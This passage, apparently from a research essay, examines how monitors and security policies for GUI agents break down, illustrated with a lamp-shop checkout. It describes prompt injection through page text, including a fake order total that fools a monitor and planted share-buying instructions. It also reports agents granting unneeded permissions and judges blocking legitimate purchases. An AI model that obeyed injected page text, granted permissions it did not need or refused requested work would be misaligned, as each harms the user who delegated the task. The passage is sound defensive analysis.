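When the screen is the only specification, nothing signals that a function now behaves differently, so a correct description of the application can become wrong without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues contrast APIs, which have numbered versions, with graphical interfaces, where even a pop-up or a renamed button can make an agent fail.

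For a security policy, though, a visible failure is better than a silent one, because people notice a refused click. If the shop removes the review page that used to follow the second "Continue", the button keeps its label and position but now places the order, and a rule that lets the agent press it freely becomes wrong. Companies often test such changes on a fraction of their customers first, so two users with identical policies may be using different versions of the application. These changes harm both writing and recognition, because they make the policy and the monitor's information about what each control does out of date.

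Descriptions written specifically for generating policies need upkeep too. According to Meng and colleagues, a website would have to revise the file listing its functions whenever it adds or changes a security-relevant one. A rule that reads the order total from a particular page element can also break when the layout changes, unless developers give that element a permanent identifier.

The last loss is **trustworthy authorship**, or knowing who wrote the text that a rule or a monitor depends on. An API's description may be mistaken or dishonest, but it comes from whoever published the API. By contrast, 92% of web pages contain material from third parties, and the median site in the top thousand draws on 66 of them, according to figures that Iqbal cites. About half of websites show content from a third party that another third party loaded, so the site's owner may not know everyone who wrote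 what appears on the page.

A browser keeps some of these parties apart, for example by stopping one site's code from reading or changing another site's content. This separation disappears when an agent takes a screenshot or converts the page to text. Iqbal observes that an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button then become the same kind of text. Suppose a seller on the lamp shop's marketplace puts the words "order total: $12" in a product description. A monitor that searches the page for the order total might accept those words as the real total, although a person would see that they are in the wrong place.

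Relying on the screen also gives an attacker a way to supply false information, whereas the other losses leave the monitor short of information. A model that reads pages to write rules can pick up injected instructions from them, which is why Conseca keeps the text of incoming emails away from its policy writer. At run time, an outsider who can influence the page's content can influence what the monitor believes the agent is about to do.

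### Isn't the accessibility tree a specification already?

A reasonable objection is that graphical applications do have a machine-readable description, the accessibility tree, and web pages also have their HTML. Blind people shop online with screen readers that depend on the tree, so it must contain enough information to place an order, and presumably enough to recognise one.

The shoppers show that the tree can support a purchase, but they need less from it than a policy writer does. They have to work out the next step on the current page, and they bring a lifetime's knowledge of how shops behave. A policy writer has to know in advance what could happen on every page. The tree and the HTML repair some of the losses, mostly in part:

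| Loss | What the tree or HTML restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of functions | The controls on the current page, including some outside the visible area | Other pages, and menus that the application creates only on opening |
| Effects | The address a link leads to, or to which a form sends its data | What the server does with the data |
| Preconditions | Disabled controls and required fields | Conditions left to the user's judgement |
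| Reversibility | Almost nothing | Whether, when and how the user can undo the action |
| Typed parameters | The name, type and current value of a field | Values from earlier pages, and which figure is the total |
| Stable identity | A role and label in place of coordinates, sometimes with a developer's identifier | A way to tell apart controls that have the same label |
| Notice of change | Differences that software can find by comparing two copies | Advance warning, and any change on the server |
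| Trustworthy authorship | The source of content that sits in a separate frame | The source of text that other parties have added to the page itself |

A tree of the current page helps most with recognizing controls. CSAgent takes the coordinates of a click on an Android phone, finds the control at that position in the tree, and reads its class and resource ID, an identifier the developer gave it. Recognition then no longer depends on window size or scroll position. Somebody still has to establish which function belongs to the identifier, because the tree doesn't include that information. The tree helps much less with writing rules. Several of the remaining gaps concern what happens after the click or on other pages, which a tree of the current page isn't meant to cover.

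HTML goes somewhat further than the tree. Here is a simplified version of the last step in the lamp order:

```
<form action="/checkout/step3" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="plan" value="monthly">
  <button>Continue</button>
</form>
```

The tree for this form contains a button named "Continue". The HTML also shows that pressing it sends data to `/checkout/step3`, including a hidden field called `plan` with the value `monthly`. Iqbal gives hidden fields as one reason the tree doesn't always show what an element does, since the browser leaves them out of the tree but submits them with the form. A policy writer who saw the HTML would have a clue about the subscription.

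It would only be a clue, however, because the address `/checkout/step3` could place the order or open another page. The code that decides this runs on the shop's server, where neither the agent nor the monitor can inspect it. Scripts may also control part of the behaviour. Iqbal notes that a script can determine what a custom control does regardless of its HTML tag, and that an accessibility attribute can turn a plain block of text into a button.

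### How good are the labels?

Many developers don't fill in the tree properly, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. The largest regular survey comes from WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation that runs an automatic checker on the home pages of the top million websites every year. According to Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, the latest run was in February 2026. Octahedroid's *How to Tackle Web Accessibility Requirements* reports from that survey that 51% of the pages had form fields without a proper label, the first time the figure has passed half. Across all the pages, 33.1% of form fields were not properly labelled.

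The trend is mixed. The previous survey, WebAIM (2025), found unlabelled fields on a smaller share of pages than the latest one (48.2%), but a slightly larger share of all fields were unlabelled (34.2%). Between the two surveys, the average number of fields on a page rose from 6.3 to 6.9. Developers seem to be labelling about the same share of fields as before but adding more fields, which leaves a little over two unlabelled fields on the average home page.

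Buttons have the same problem. In the 2026 survey, 30.6% of pages had at least one button with no text that software could read, and 46.3% had an empty link, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. An agent that works from screenshots may recognise a shopping cart icon on such a button, but a monitor that relies on the tree will find only an unnamed button.

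The total number of errors on a page is a poor guide to how much software can learn from its accessibility tree. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports 56.1 errors per page in 2026, up from 51 the year before. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the errors were text with too little contrast, which makes no difference to software that reads the tree. Shopping sites had the most errors of any category that year, with an average of 71.2, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that their trees are worse. The survey also covers only home pages, so it leaves out the cart and checkout pages that an order goes through, often after a login.

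The best recent figures for mobile apps come from *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which examined 49,822 screens from at least 700 apps in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of tasks recorded on Android phones. Of the controls and images with no visible text, 57.27% had a description that a screen reader could use instead. The figure was 72.26% for buttons but only 27.21% for input controls, a group that includes text fields, checkboxes and switches. Counting the hint text inside an empty field as a description raised the figure for input controls only to 30.99%.

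That is a problem for the $50 rule, because input controls, such as the quantity box and the ticked box for monthly delivery, hold the values that a policy would need to check. But the study makes the labelling look worse than it is. A checkbox with no description of its own often has a caption beside it, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a screen reader can sometimes use text from related elements. They didn't count most of these alternatives. They also couldn't separate decorative images, which need no description, from meaningful ones. WebAIM accepts several kinds of label that the Android study left out, so the gap between their figures for input controls doesn't show that phone apps are worse than websites.

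Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that, among tappable graphics with no text, the ones people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. About 3.5 points of this came from which graphic people chose on a given screen, and the rest from which screens they visited. This matters for testing agents or monitors on recorded tasks, because a monitor that depends on labels could do better there than in ordinary use, although the researchers say their data can't establish whether this happens.

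Market pressure doesn't seem to help much. In an older collection of Android screens from 2017, the same study found lower coverage in apps rated above 4.5 stars (17.61%) than in apps rated below 3.5 (19.38%). The difference is negligible, but suggests most users either don't notice missing descriptions or don't hold them against an app.

Desktop software has similar gaps, though the evidence is thinner. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that gathered training data for GUI agents on several operating systems, found that some macOS system applications expose only limited accessibility information. The project supplemented the accessibility tree with screenshots and inferred labels for some controls from the text and layout around them. This is sensible for training an agent, but an inferred label is a weaker basis for a security rule because it is a guess about the control rather than the application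 developer's own description. *Tactile* adds that accessibility data can be out of date, that some controls have a role but no name, and that some list actions that don't reliably change anything.

A wrong or vague label is harder to detect than a missing one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1.95% of the descriptions in AndroidControl were placeholders such as "image" or "button", but their keyword list would miss a fluent description of the wrong function. For *ScreenAudit* (2025), two researchers instead reviewed participants' analyses of 14 mobile screens and identified 163 accessibility errors, counting poor label quality separately from missing labels. Fourteen screens are too few to estimate a rate for apps in general.

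Even an accurate label may not be enough for a policy. WebAIM's 2025 survey found ambiguous link text, such as "click here", "more" or "continue", on 13.7% of home pages. A checker that looks only for missing labels would pass the button in the lamp order on all three checkout pages. The button's label correctly indicates that the process will continue, but it doesn't distinguish the click that opens the address form from the one that charges the card.

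## Can a model or a user judge each action from the screen instead?

If nobody has described an application's functions, one option is to do without a policy for that application. A second model can check each action the agent proposes and stop the harmful ones, or the user can approve important actions. Failing that, a browser or operating system can limit the agent to certain websites and applications, without restricting what it does there. A large part of the appeal of these methods is that the application's developer doesn't have to describe anything.

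### Before the click or after it

A second model that judges a click beforehand has only the current page and must predict what will happen. If it waits until after the click, it can read the result from the next page, but by then the shop may have charged the card. Lee and colleagues (2025), who built a checker for phone agents called VeriSafe Agent, call this the forward assessment problem.

The function that a click triggers depends on the state *s* and the action *a*, and so does the next state, *s′*. A judge that waits can observe *s′*. A judge that acts in time has to settle for a prediction,

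ŝ′ = W(s, a),

where W stands in for the application's code, which the judge doesn't have. In practice W is a language model's general knowledge of how websites and apps tend to behave. Any mistake in W carries straight through to the verdict. If the judge expects "Continue" to open the address form, it can be entirely right about address forms and still let the order go.

Checking an action afterwards is fine if the action is reversible. For example, an agent that changes the display language can change it back. But someone has to decide which clicks can wait for a later check. That requires knowing whether each click is reversible, which isn't usually shown on the screen.

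Even trained people can't always predict an action's consequences from the screen. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had annotators spend up to an hour on each website looking for actions that change something, and then label each one's risk. Some consequences became clear only after the action, so the labelling tool let annotators revise a label once they had seen the result. When they couldn't settle an action's risk any other way, they carried it out, which isn't an option for a judge that has to decide before the click.

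### How well do models judge a single action?

The annotators produced 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites. *Safe* actions have no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it. *Low-risk* actions have minor effects that the user can reverse, such as adding an item to a cart. *High-risk* actions, such as posting the review or sending an email, have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal or financial risk. A model receives the proposed action and the page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and has to predict the label.

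General-purpose models did badly at this in 2025. Zheng and colleagues report that even frontier models got fewer than 60% of the labels right, and most caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught between 26% and 51%, depending on the test set and the form of the input. The small model GPT-4o-mini caught 79.5% of high-risk actions on one test set but recognised only 22% of the low-risk ones, presumably because it labelled too many actions high-risk.

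When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on just under 2,000 of the labelled actions, its accuracy rose from 37% to 80% and its recall on high-risk actions (the share of them it caught) rose from 20% to 76%. The trained model caught 90.2% of high-risk actions on new websites of kinds covered in training, but 66.8% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data left out. Zheng and colleagues don't consider this good enough to deploy. They point out that even 95% recall would let through one high-risk action in twenty.

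In one example, models mistakenly labelled a click on a "Checkout" button high-risk, although it didn't place the order. In another, they flagged intermediate steps of a US passport application, although the user commits only at the final "Submit". In both cases the models relied on what the page appeared to be about, because they had no reliable information about what the button did. The lamp shop's "Continue" button poses the same problem, but here the errors happened to be on the cautious side.

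WebGuard's labels also describe how serious an action is in general, so buying a $44 lamp and buying a $400 television would get the same label. A perfect WebGuard classifier could make the agent stop and ask before any order, but it couldn't apply the $50 rule. WebGuard's test data excludes deliberate attacks, so the figures apply only to websites without them.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

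Models have judged most actions correctly in easy cases. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) asked three general-purpose models to classify 324 actions from desktop tasks as appropriate next steps, harmless but unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 79.9% right, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best score looks like a big improvement on WebGuard's and probably reflects some real progress, but the two tests use different labels and applications. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

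The 79.9% combines widely varying results. Gemini made no mistakes on the 49 actions from ordinary task runs, all of which were fine to allow. On the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, no system got more than 57% right.

These hazards resemble the ticked box for monthly delivery. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 desktop tasks that their agent could already complete, kept the instructions unchanged, and altered the surroundings to make 45 riskier versions. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The altered browser also contains history from other sites, so an agent that deletes everything completes the task but destroys data the user wanted to keep. Pressing "delete" is a sensible step towards the goal, but whether it does harm depends on what else the browser contains.

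Without a judge, the agent (based on Claude Sonnet 4.5) completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and the other 17 unsafely. With Gemini checking every action, unsafe completions fell to 15 and safe ones stayed at 28. The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded safely without it. With only 45 tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance.

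The judge was right about four in five single actions but made almost no difference to results on whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the same circumstances mislead both the agent and the judge. That seems to me the right explanation of the numbers, or at least the simplest, because the judge sees the same screen as the agent and gets no additional information when the screen omits the decisive fact.

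### Does it help to predict the next screen first?

Two systems from 2026 address the forward assessment problem by having the judge write a prediction before giving a verdict. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the current page, the proposed action, the task, the most recent steps and a set of general safety policies. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the predicted outcome would violate. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

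The long-term part is for actions that look harmless at first. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent gets one project running by changing the computer's main Python version, but this breaks other software that depends on the old version.

On WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection on websites, an agent based on GPT-4o complied with the policies in 54.8% of tasks without protection and 97.6% with SAFEPRED. On OS-Harm, a desktop benchmark, compliance rose from 87% to 99%. The agent also completed more of its tasks on both. However, these figures depend partly on the judgement of another language model, which decided what counted as compliance.

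A separate test on recorded WASP runs shows more clearly what prediction contributes. SAFEPRED labelled 90.6% of individual steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe ones. Two judges that made no predictions got 89.4% and 89.5% right, so the advantage was about one percentage point. When most steps are safe, a judge can also be highly accurate and still miss many of the unsafe ones. SAFEPRED's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it missed about 29% of unsafe steps if a fifth of all steps were unsafe, and more than half if only a tenth were.

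*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) does something similar for phones. It trains a small model to describe the next screen in words, since a safety decision rarely needs the exact picture, and then to label the action safe or unsafe. On yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would contain, the model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. The gap between the model and people is fairly small, but even people got about one question in six wrong.

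Using predictions to judge safety was harder. Yu and colleagues' model classified 204 recordings of phone tasks, half of which contained a safety violation. It got 69.6% right, slightly more than GPT-5.1 (67.6%), even though the recordings showed everything that had happened. It caught 79.4% of the violations but also flagged about 41 of the 102 safe recordings, a figure calculated from its precision.

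Some of this caution may come from the training data. In one synthetic example, a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon. The agent clicks the checkout button, which opens the payment page, and the example labels the click unsafe because of "unauthorized financial execution". But the user asked for the T-shirt, and opening the payment page doesn't buy it. A judge trained on examples like this could learn to block purchases that users requested.

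A judge that reads the screen is exposed to the same content that may have misled the agent. In Yu and colleagues' case study, text inside a photo-sharing app contained an instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. An untrained judge approved opening the trading app, while the trained one classified the instruction as an injection and rejected the action.

### What blocking costs

Stopping harmful actions is easy if a system can refuse everything, so the cost in harmless work matters. Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They report weighted scores, from which simple algebra gives these approximate rates without and with SeerGuard:

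| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |

With the judge on, both agents completed about a third as many high-risk tasks, but they also failed at roughly a quarter of the harmless tasks they used to complete. Few people would keep using an assistant that refused one ordinary request in four or five, and those who did would try to turn the judge off.

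Small error rates also add up over a long task. If 4.5% of safe steps trigger a false alarm and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 safe steps has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.955²⁰). SAFEPRED lets the agent try again, so a false alarm may only add extra steps.

Correctly blocking an action can still prevent an agent from finishing its task. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a shop that adds a warranty to the user's cart. Pressing "Checkout" is the right next step for the purchase the user requested, but it would also buy the warranty. Blocking the click leaves the agent stuck. The paper's system, Veer, removes the warranty and then lets the agent check out.

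Veer first records what the user authorised, using only the original instruction so that nothing on a web page can expand that authorisation. Before each action, it combines the current page with relevant facts from earlier ones and predicts what the action would cause. If the predicted outcome includes something the user didn't authorise, Veer works out what must change and what must stay. It plans the clicks before touching the live page, checks the result of each one, and then returns control to the agent. In the lamp example, it would untick the monthly delivery box and leave the lamp in the cart.

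Yang and colleagues tested Veer on web pages with deceptive designs. On tasks with one such trick, Veer cut the share in which the agent fell for it from 29.5% to 4.5%, and raised the share that the agent completed without falling for it from 60.2% to 85.2%. When they changed Veer to block bad actions without repairing the page, overall task completion fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. The agent completed 50.0% of tasks without falling for the trick, which is lower than with no defence.

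SAFEPRED did poorly in the same tests. Its agent fell for 28.4% of the single tricks, almost the same as the unprotected agent. On a second benchmark, in tasks where the shop slipped a donation into the cart, it failed in 39 of 45 cases, against 37 without protection. The comparison isn't fair, because Yang and colleagues adapted SAFEPRED themselves and its designers built it mainly for other dangers. Still, it shows that a score of 97.6% on one benchmark guarantees little about the score on another. Similarly, a judge called DeAction had a reported accuracy of 84% on its own benchmark but only 58% in OSGuard's tests.

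Veer comes closest to handling the $50 rule because its record of the user's instruction can include constraints such as "up to $50". In one set of tests, the shop changed the price in the cart before the purchase. This attack succeeded in 39 of 45 cases against the unprotected agent and in none against the agent with Veer. But a language model still decides whether the page satisfies the constraint, whereas a policy's "order total ≤ 50" is a plain comparison. Veer also depends on what the browser shows. If the shop's server adds a subscription that no page mentions, Veer can't detect or remove it.

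### Asking the user

The user has an advantage over any model judge because they know what the purchase is for. Someone who reads "Send this lamp to 14 Mill Lane for $44?" may notice that the address belongs to a cousin, even if no rule mentions addresses.

Asking the user for approval works only if the user reads the question. WebGuard's design lets users choose whether the agent pauses only for high-risk actions or for low-risk ones as well. With the second setting, a user would have to approve every item that goes into the cart, and someone who has to watch every step may gain little from delegating the shopping. People also tend to approve questions out of habit after a dozen harmless ones, and a fast agent can ask that many in a few minutes.

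*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) summarises earlier research on phone permissions and browser warnings, in which people granted too much because of habit, poor understanding and trust in familiar apps. Warning fatigue isn't inevitable, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), one of the cited studies, found that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. Rare and specific questions seem to get more attention.

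Asking the user to confirm an action still requires a model to recognise it from the screen, because a confirmation request can only be specific if the system has identified the action. Progent's approval requests can name the tool and the arguments that a policy change would newly allow, but a confirmation system for the lamp shop has to infer "place an order for $44, repeating monthly" from a click on "Continue". If it misses the ticked box, the user will approve a single order and get a subscription. If it doesn't recognise the click as an order, it won't request confirmation at all.

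Users may not know the interface either. People in Yu and colleagues' comparison were wrong about the next screen one time in six, and WebGuard's annotators sometimes had to try an action to find out what it did. A user who has delegated a task in an unfamiliar application is probably in a worse position than either group. They know whether they want to spend $44, but they can't reliably tell whether clicking a particular button will spend it.

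### When the agent answers the permission pop-up

Android already shows users a confirmation dialog with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons when an app requests access to the microphone or contact list. A GUI agent can press those buttons too, so it may end up making the decision that this safeguard leaves to the user.

To find out what agents do with such dialogs, *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* inserted artificial ones into 67 ordinary tasks across five Android apps. Each dialog appeared at the third step. Some requested a permission that the task needed, such as microphone access for a Zoom meeting. The others requested something unnecessary, such as microphone access for a clock app when the user only wanted to set an alarm. Three outside experts checked the classification, and their allow-or-deny judgements agreed 95.8% of the time. The test covered four models and 1,072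 trials in all:

| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with strict prompt | Unneeded, with strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

The strict prompt told the agent to identify the task and the permission, and to deny the permission unless it was strictly necessary. This almost eliminated unneeded grants, but the agents also refused most of the permissions they needed. A gentler prompt that only asked whether the task required the permission worked better for Gemini, which still granted 94.0% of needed permissions and cut unneeded grants to 22.7%. With the same prompt, GPT-5 granted only 34.9% of the permissions it needed.

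The models' decisions also depended on details that shouldn't determine whether a request is granted. During calendar tasks, they granted a request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the Calendar app, and in none when the same request named a music app. In another comparison, all four models received an identical dialog, in which Calendar requested the user's contacts in order to share playlists. They were much more likely to allow it during a calendar task than during a music task, although sharing playlists has nothing to do with creating an event or keeping a calendar.

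The test was narrow, with only five apps and artificial dialogs, and some users would willingly grant a few of the "unneeded" permissions. But the dialogs were about as easy as on-screen security decisions get, because each one named the app, the permission and the reason, and the agent received these details both as text and in a screenshot. The button in the lamp shop provides far less information.

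### Permissions for a whole site or application

An Android permission also shows the weakness of coarse rules. Once the agent has allowed the clock app to use the microphone, the app keeps that access until someone withdraws it, whatever the next task is. Agent products have similar permissions for websites and applications, usually combined with confirmations. Companies change the details often, so the date of any description matters.

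Anthropic launched its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, as a pilot in August 2025. Users could grant or withdraw access to individual websites, and the agent asked before it made a purchase, published anything or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services. According to OpenAI's January 2025 announcement, Operator asked for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, required closer supervision on sensitive sites, and was trained to decline banking transactions. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, developers can restrict a computer-use agent to a list of websites and desktop applications.

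Google published a more detailed design for Chrome's Gemini agent in December 2025. It relies on Agent Origin Sets, where an origin is roughly one website as the browser identifies it. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A gating component checks whether a new origin is relevant before adding it, without reading untrusted web content. Chrome also hides embedded content from the agent if it comes from an origin outside the sets. This restores some of the separation between different authors' content that is lost in a screenshot.

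Google's design also includes a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model receives information about the action but not the raw page, so injected text can't easily reach it, but it also has less evidence about what "Continue" does. Chrome prompts the user to confirm purchases, payments and messages.

Site permissions have a big advantage over everything else in this section because they need no prediction. A browser can identify with certainty which site a page comes from, so ordinary software can enforce the rule. Site permissions would also help against the Operator attack, because an agent confined to GitHub couldn't have followed the link to the attacker's page unless the gating component had accepted that page as relevant to the task.

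The $50 rule shows where they stop. Suppose the user wants the agent to be able to buy the $44 lamp but not a $400 television from the same shop:

| Permission for the shop's site | $44 lamp | $400 television |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Refused | Refused |
| Read only | Refused | Refused |
| Read, click and type | Goes through | Goes through |
| The same, with confirmation of purchases | User decides | User decides |

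Both orders are treated the same in every row, because a site permission covers only where the agent is and whether it may act there, not the function or the amount. The last row comes closest to separating them, but there only the user knows the limit, and the browser still has to recognise the purchase before it can ask.

Some shops send customers to a separate payment site, and blocking that site would let the agent fill a cart but not pay. But a shop that keeps the customer's card on file can take the payment on its own site, so the same permission covers browsing, ordering and subscribing.

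Attacks that stay on one site get through for the same reason. An injected comment on GitHub could tell the agent to copy code from the user's private project into a public issue. The agent would read from and write to the same site, so a rule about origins would permit every step.

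## Can the missing documentation be recovered from source code?

A permission for a whole shopping site doesn't refer to orders, but the code that runs when someone presses the order button already specifies precisely what placing an order involves. CSAgent uses this code in place of the documentation that graphical applications lack.

Most graphical applications are event-driven. When the user operates a control, the application runs the code attached to it, called an event handler. Gong and colleagues argue that these handlers are exactly the functions a GUI agent can trigger. A list of handlers could then replace an API's list of endpoints, and the code behind each handler could replace each endpoint's description.

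*UI-CTX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a difference that is visible in code but not on screen. Two Android apps each have a button marked "LOGIN", and both buttons use the internet permission. The first app, a messaging app, sends the user's password to a web server, as expected. The second, a phishing copy, emails the password to someone else. The difference is clear from the code that handles each button, because only the phishing app's handler calls a mail library.

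The UI-CTX tool classifies what a control does by analysing the code behind it. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 95.2% higher than that of a method based on permissions. It was only 8.2% higher than that of a simpler method based on sequences of calls in the code, so most of the benefit seems to come from analysing the code in some form.

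### From source files to policies

CSAgent analyses an Android app before any agent uses it. A plain text search first picks out the source files that deal with the interface. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then searches these files for event handlers. Gong and colleagues use a language model for this step because Android's standard callback for a tap is `onClick`, but programmers can assign it a method with any name. For each handler, the model records the methods the handler calls and the class and resource ID of its control.

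A handler is often only a line or two long, and the code that performs the action is several calls away. CSAgent therefore uses CodeQL, a tool for querying source code like a database, to build a call graph of the code each handler triggers. The rest of the process is the same as for a documented application, except that the policy-writing model reads handlers and call graphs instead of a manual.

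### One button, from tap to rule

Suppose the lamp shop has an Android app with this simplified checkout code:

```
<Button android:id="@+id/btn_next" android:text="Continue" />

btnNext.setOnClickListener(v -> advance());

void advance() {
  if (step < 3) showStep(step + 1);
  else submitCart();
}

void submitCart() {
  server.post("/orders", cart.items(), cart.total(),
              monthlyBox.isChecked());
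}
```

The text search would probably select this file because it contains `setOnClickListener`. The model would record that tapping the `Button` with the ID `btn_next` runs `advance`. That name is vague, but the call graph leads from `advance` to `submitCart` and then to `server.post`. Unlike the label "Continue", the code shows the policy writer that the button places an order on the last step, that the order has a total, and that the app sends the state of the monthly delivery box with it.

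With illustrative names, the policy might look like this:

```
function:   Button / btn_next
desc:       opens the next checkout step; on the last step,
            places the order
sec_level:  conditional
intent:     buy_item

rule 1
  ctx_id:      order_total
  constraint:  order_total ≤ spending_limit

rule 2
  ctx_id:      monthly_delivery
  constraint:  monthly_delivery = requested_by_user
```

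When someone asks the agent to buy a lamp for up to $50, CSAgent selects the intent `buy_item` and sets `spending_limit` to 50. When the agent later taps the screen at (540, 1980), CSAgent finds the control at that position in the accessibility tree and reads its package (the app's unique name), class and resource ID. It uses these to find the policy above, and ordinary software checks the two rules. If either fails, CSAgent asks the user to decide or gives the agent a hint about what to change.

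The example also shows two difficulties. The policy is attached to a button that places an order only the third time it appears. Applying the rules at all three steps does little harm here, since it would only refuse an expensive order early. But if a user wants the agent to fill in the address and stop before paying, the rules can't distinguish the second press from the third unless the monitor can detect which step the app has reached.

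The other difficulty is getting the total. Gong and colleagues list five sources for the values in a policy: the user's request, a system API, a system command, the function's parameters and the agent's own history. A tap has no parameters. The history would include the quantity the agent typed, but not the delivery charge the shop added. CSAgent currently gets system values through command-line tools such as ADB, which controls an Android device from a computer. ADB can also extract the text on the screen, so the monitor could get the total that way, but it would again have to pick the right figure from several. The source code would help because it shows which text field displays `cart.total()`.

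### How much of an app does the analysis find?

Gong and colleagues ran their analysis on the apps in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, and counted the interface elements it extracted. They ran two earlier tools on the same apps:

| Tool | What it works from | Elements found (CSAgent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| CSAgent | Source code | 100 |
| AutoDroid | The running app, which it explores | 52 |
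| UI-CTX | The compiled app | 24 |

CSAgent found 1.93 times as many elements as AutoDroid and 4.12 times as many as UI-CTX. (The paper's introduction has "1.93× to 4.12× more", but the results section gives increases of 0.93× and 3.12×, so the larger numbers are ratios.)

This is good evidence that source code contains many controls that the other two tools miss. But we can't tell how many CSAgent misses, because the comparison has no complete list of an app's functions. In an app with 200 functions, the ratio would be about the same if CSAgent found 80 and a rival found 41, or if CSAgent found 190 and the rival found 98. Finding 80 would be useless as the basis for a default-deny policy, while finding 190 might be quite good. A higher count could also include mistakes, such as handlers that the model matched to the wrong control.

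The three tools also had different information and purposes. Li and colleagues designed UI-CTX to work out what a control does in an app whose source is unavailable, which is harder than listing handlers from source. Gong and colleagues say they didn't compare CSAgent with another source-based method mainly because they lacked a suitable tool.

AutoDroid and UI-CTX found some elements that CSAgent missed. According to Gong and colleagues, most of these had no real effect, and many only opened a menu. They had told the model to ignore such controls to save tokens. That is reasonable for writing rules, but it creates a problem at run time, because an unlisted control that the agent taps could be either a menu that CSAgent left out on purpose or a dangerous function that it missed.

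Gong and colleagues describe a cautious fallback for missing functions, in which the system asks the user or has the agent make a new plan. It isn't clear how this fits with their results. In their tests, a failed policy check ended the task, so an agent that had to stop at every unlisted menu would have completed very little. Yet CSAgent reduced task completion on AndroidWorld by less than 5%. The most likely explanation is that taps on unlisted controls were allowed. If so, any function the analysis missed would be unprotected.

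### How well did the policies work?

AndroidWorld measures whether agents complete tasks and includes no attacks, so Gong and colleagues made their own mismatched pairs of requests and actions, as they did for AgentBench. CSAgent's first policies allowed 1.21% of the mismatched actions, compared with 5.09% for the system that generated a policy before every action. CSAgent slowed the agent by less than 5%, while the other system slowed it by about 34%.

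The average app had about 150 policies, one for each combination of function and intent, which is more than eleven times the average for AgentDojo's documented tools. The number of policies grew more slowly than app size. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of security-critical functions in any app, which is plausible. But the same curve would appear if the model overlooked more functions in larger apps, and nobody can distinguish the two explanations without a reference list.

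The tests were probably fairly easy. For example, a test might pair a request to set an alarm with a tap that deletes a contact, which a system can catch because the function is unrelated to the request. A $400 order from a user who asked for a $44 lamp is harder to catch, because the function and the intent are both right and only the amount is wrong. The single figure of 1.21% doesn't show how CSAgent handles such cases. Also, if the test actions came only from functions that the analysis had already found, the tests couldn't measure errors caused by functions it missed.

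#### The headline figure

The paper's headline figure combines the GUI results with those for APIs and shell commands. One version reported that CSAgent stopped 99.36% of attacks, based on the geometric mean of the attack success rates on the three benchmarks:

(1.97 × 0.11 × 1.21)^(1/3) ≈ 0.64%.

The ordinary average of the same three numbers is 1.10%, which would make the headline figure 98.9%. The difference is small, but a geometric mean is a poor choice for attack rates because a single zero makes the mean zero. For example, a system that stopped every attack on one benchmark and none on the other two would get a perfect score.

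Gong and colleagues regarded the AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded as a content safety problem outside the scope of access control. The December 2025 version of their paper left out one attack, which brought the attack success rate on that benchmark to 0%. Its headline defence rate of 99.56% matches 100% minus the simple average of the benchmarks' attack success rates (0%, 0.11% and 1.21%). In January 2026, they changed the abstract again to claim a successful defence against all attacks in the benchmarks. For GUI agents, the relevant figure in both 2025 calculations is 1.21%.

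#### Refinement

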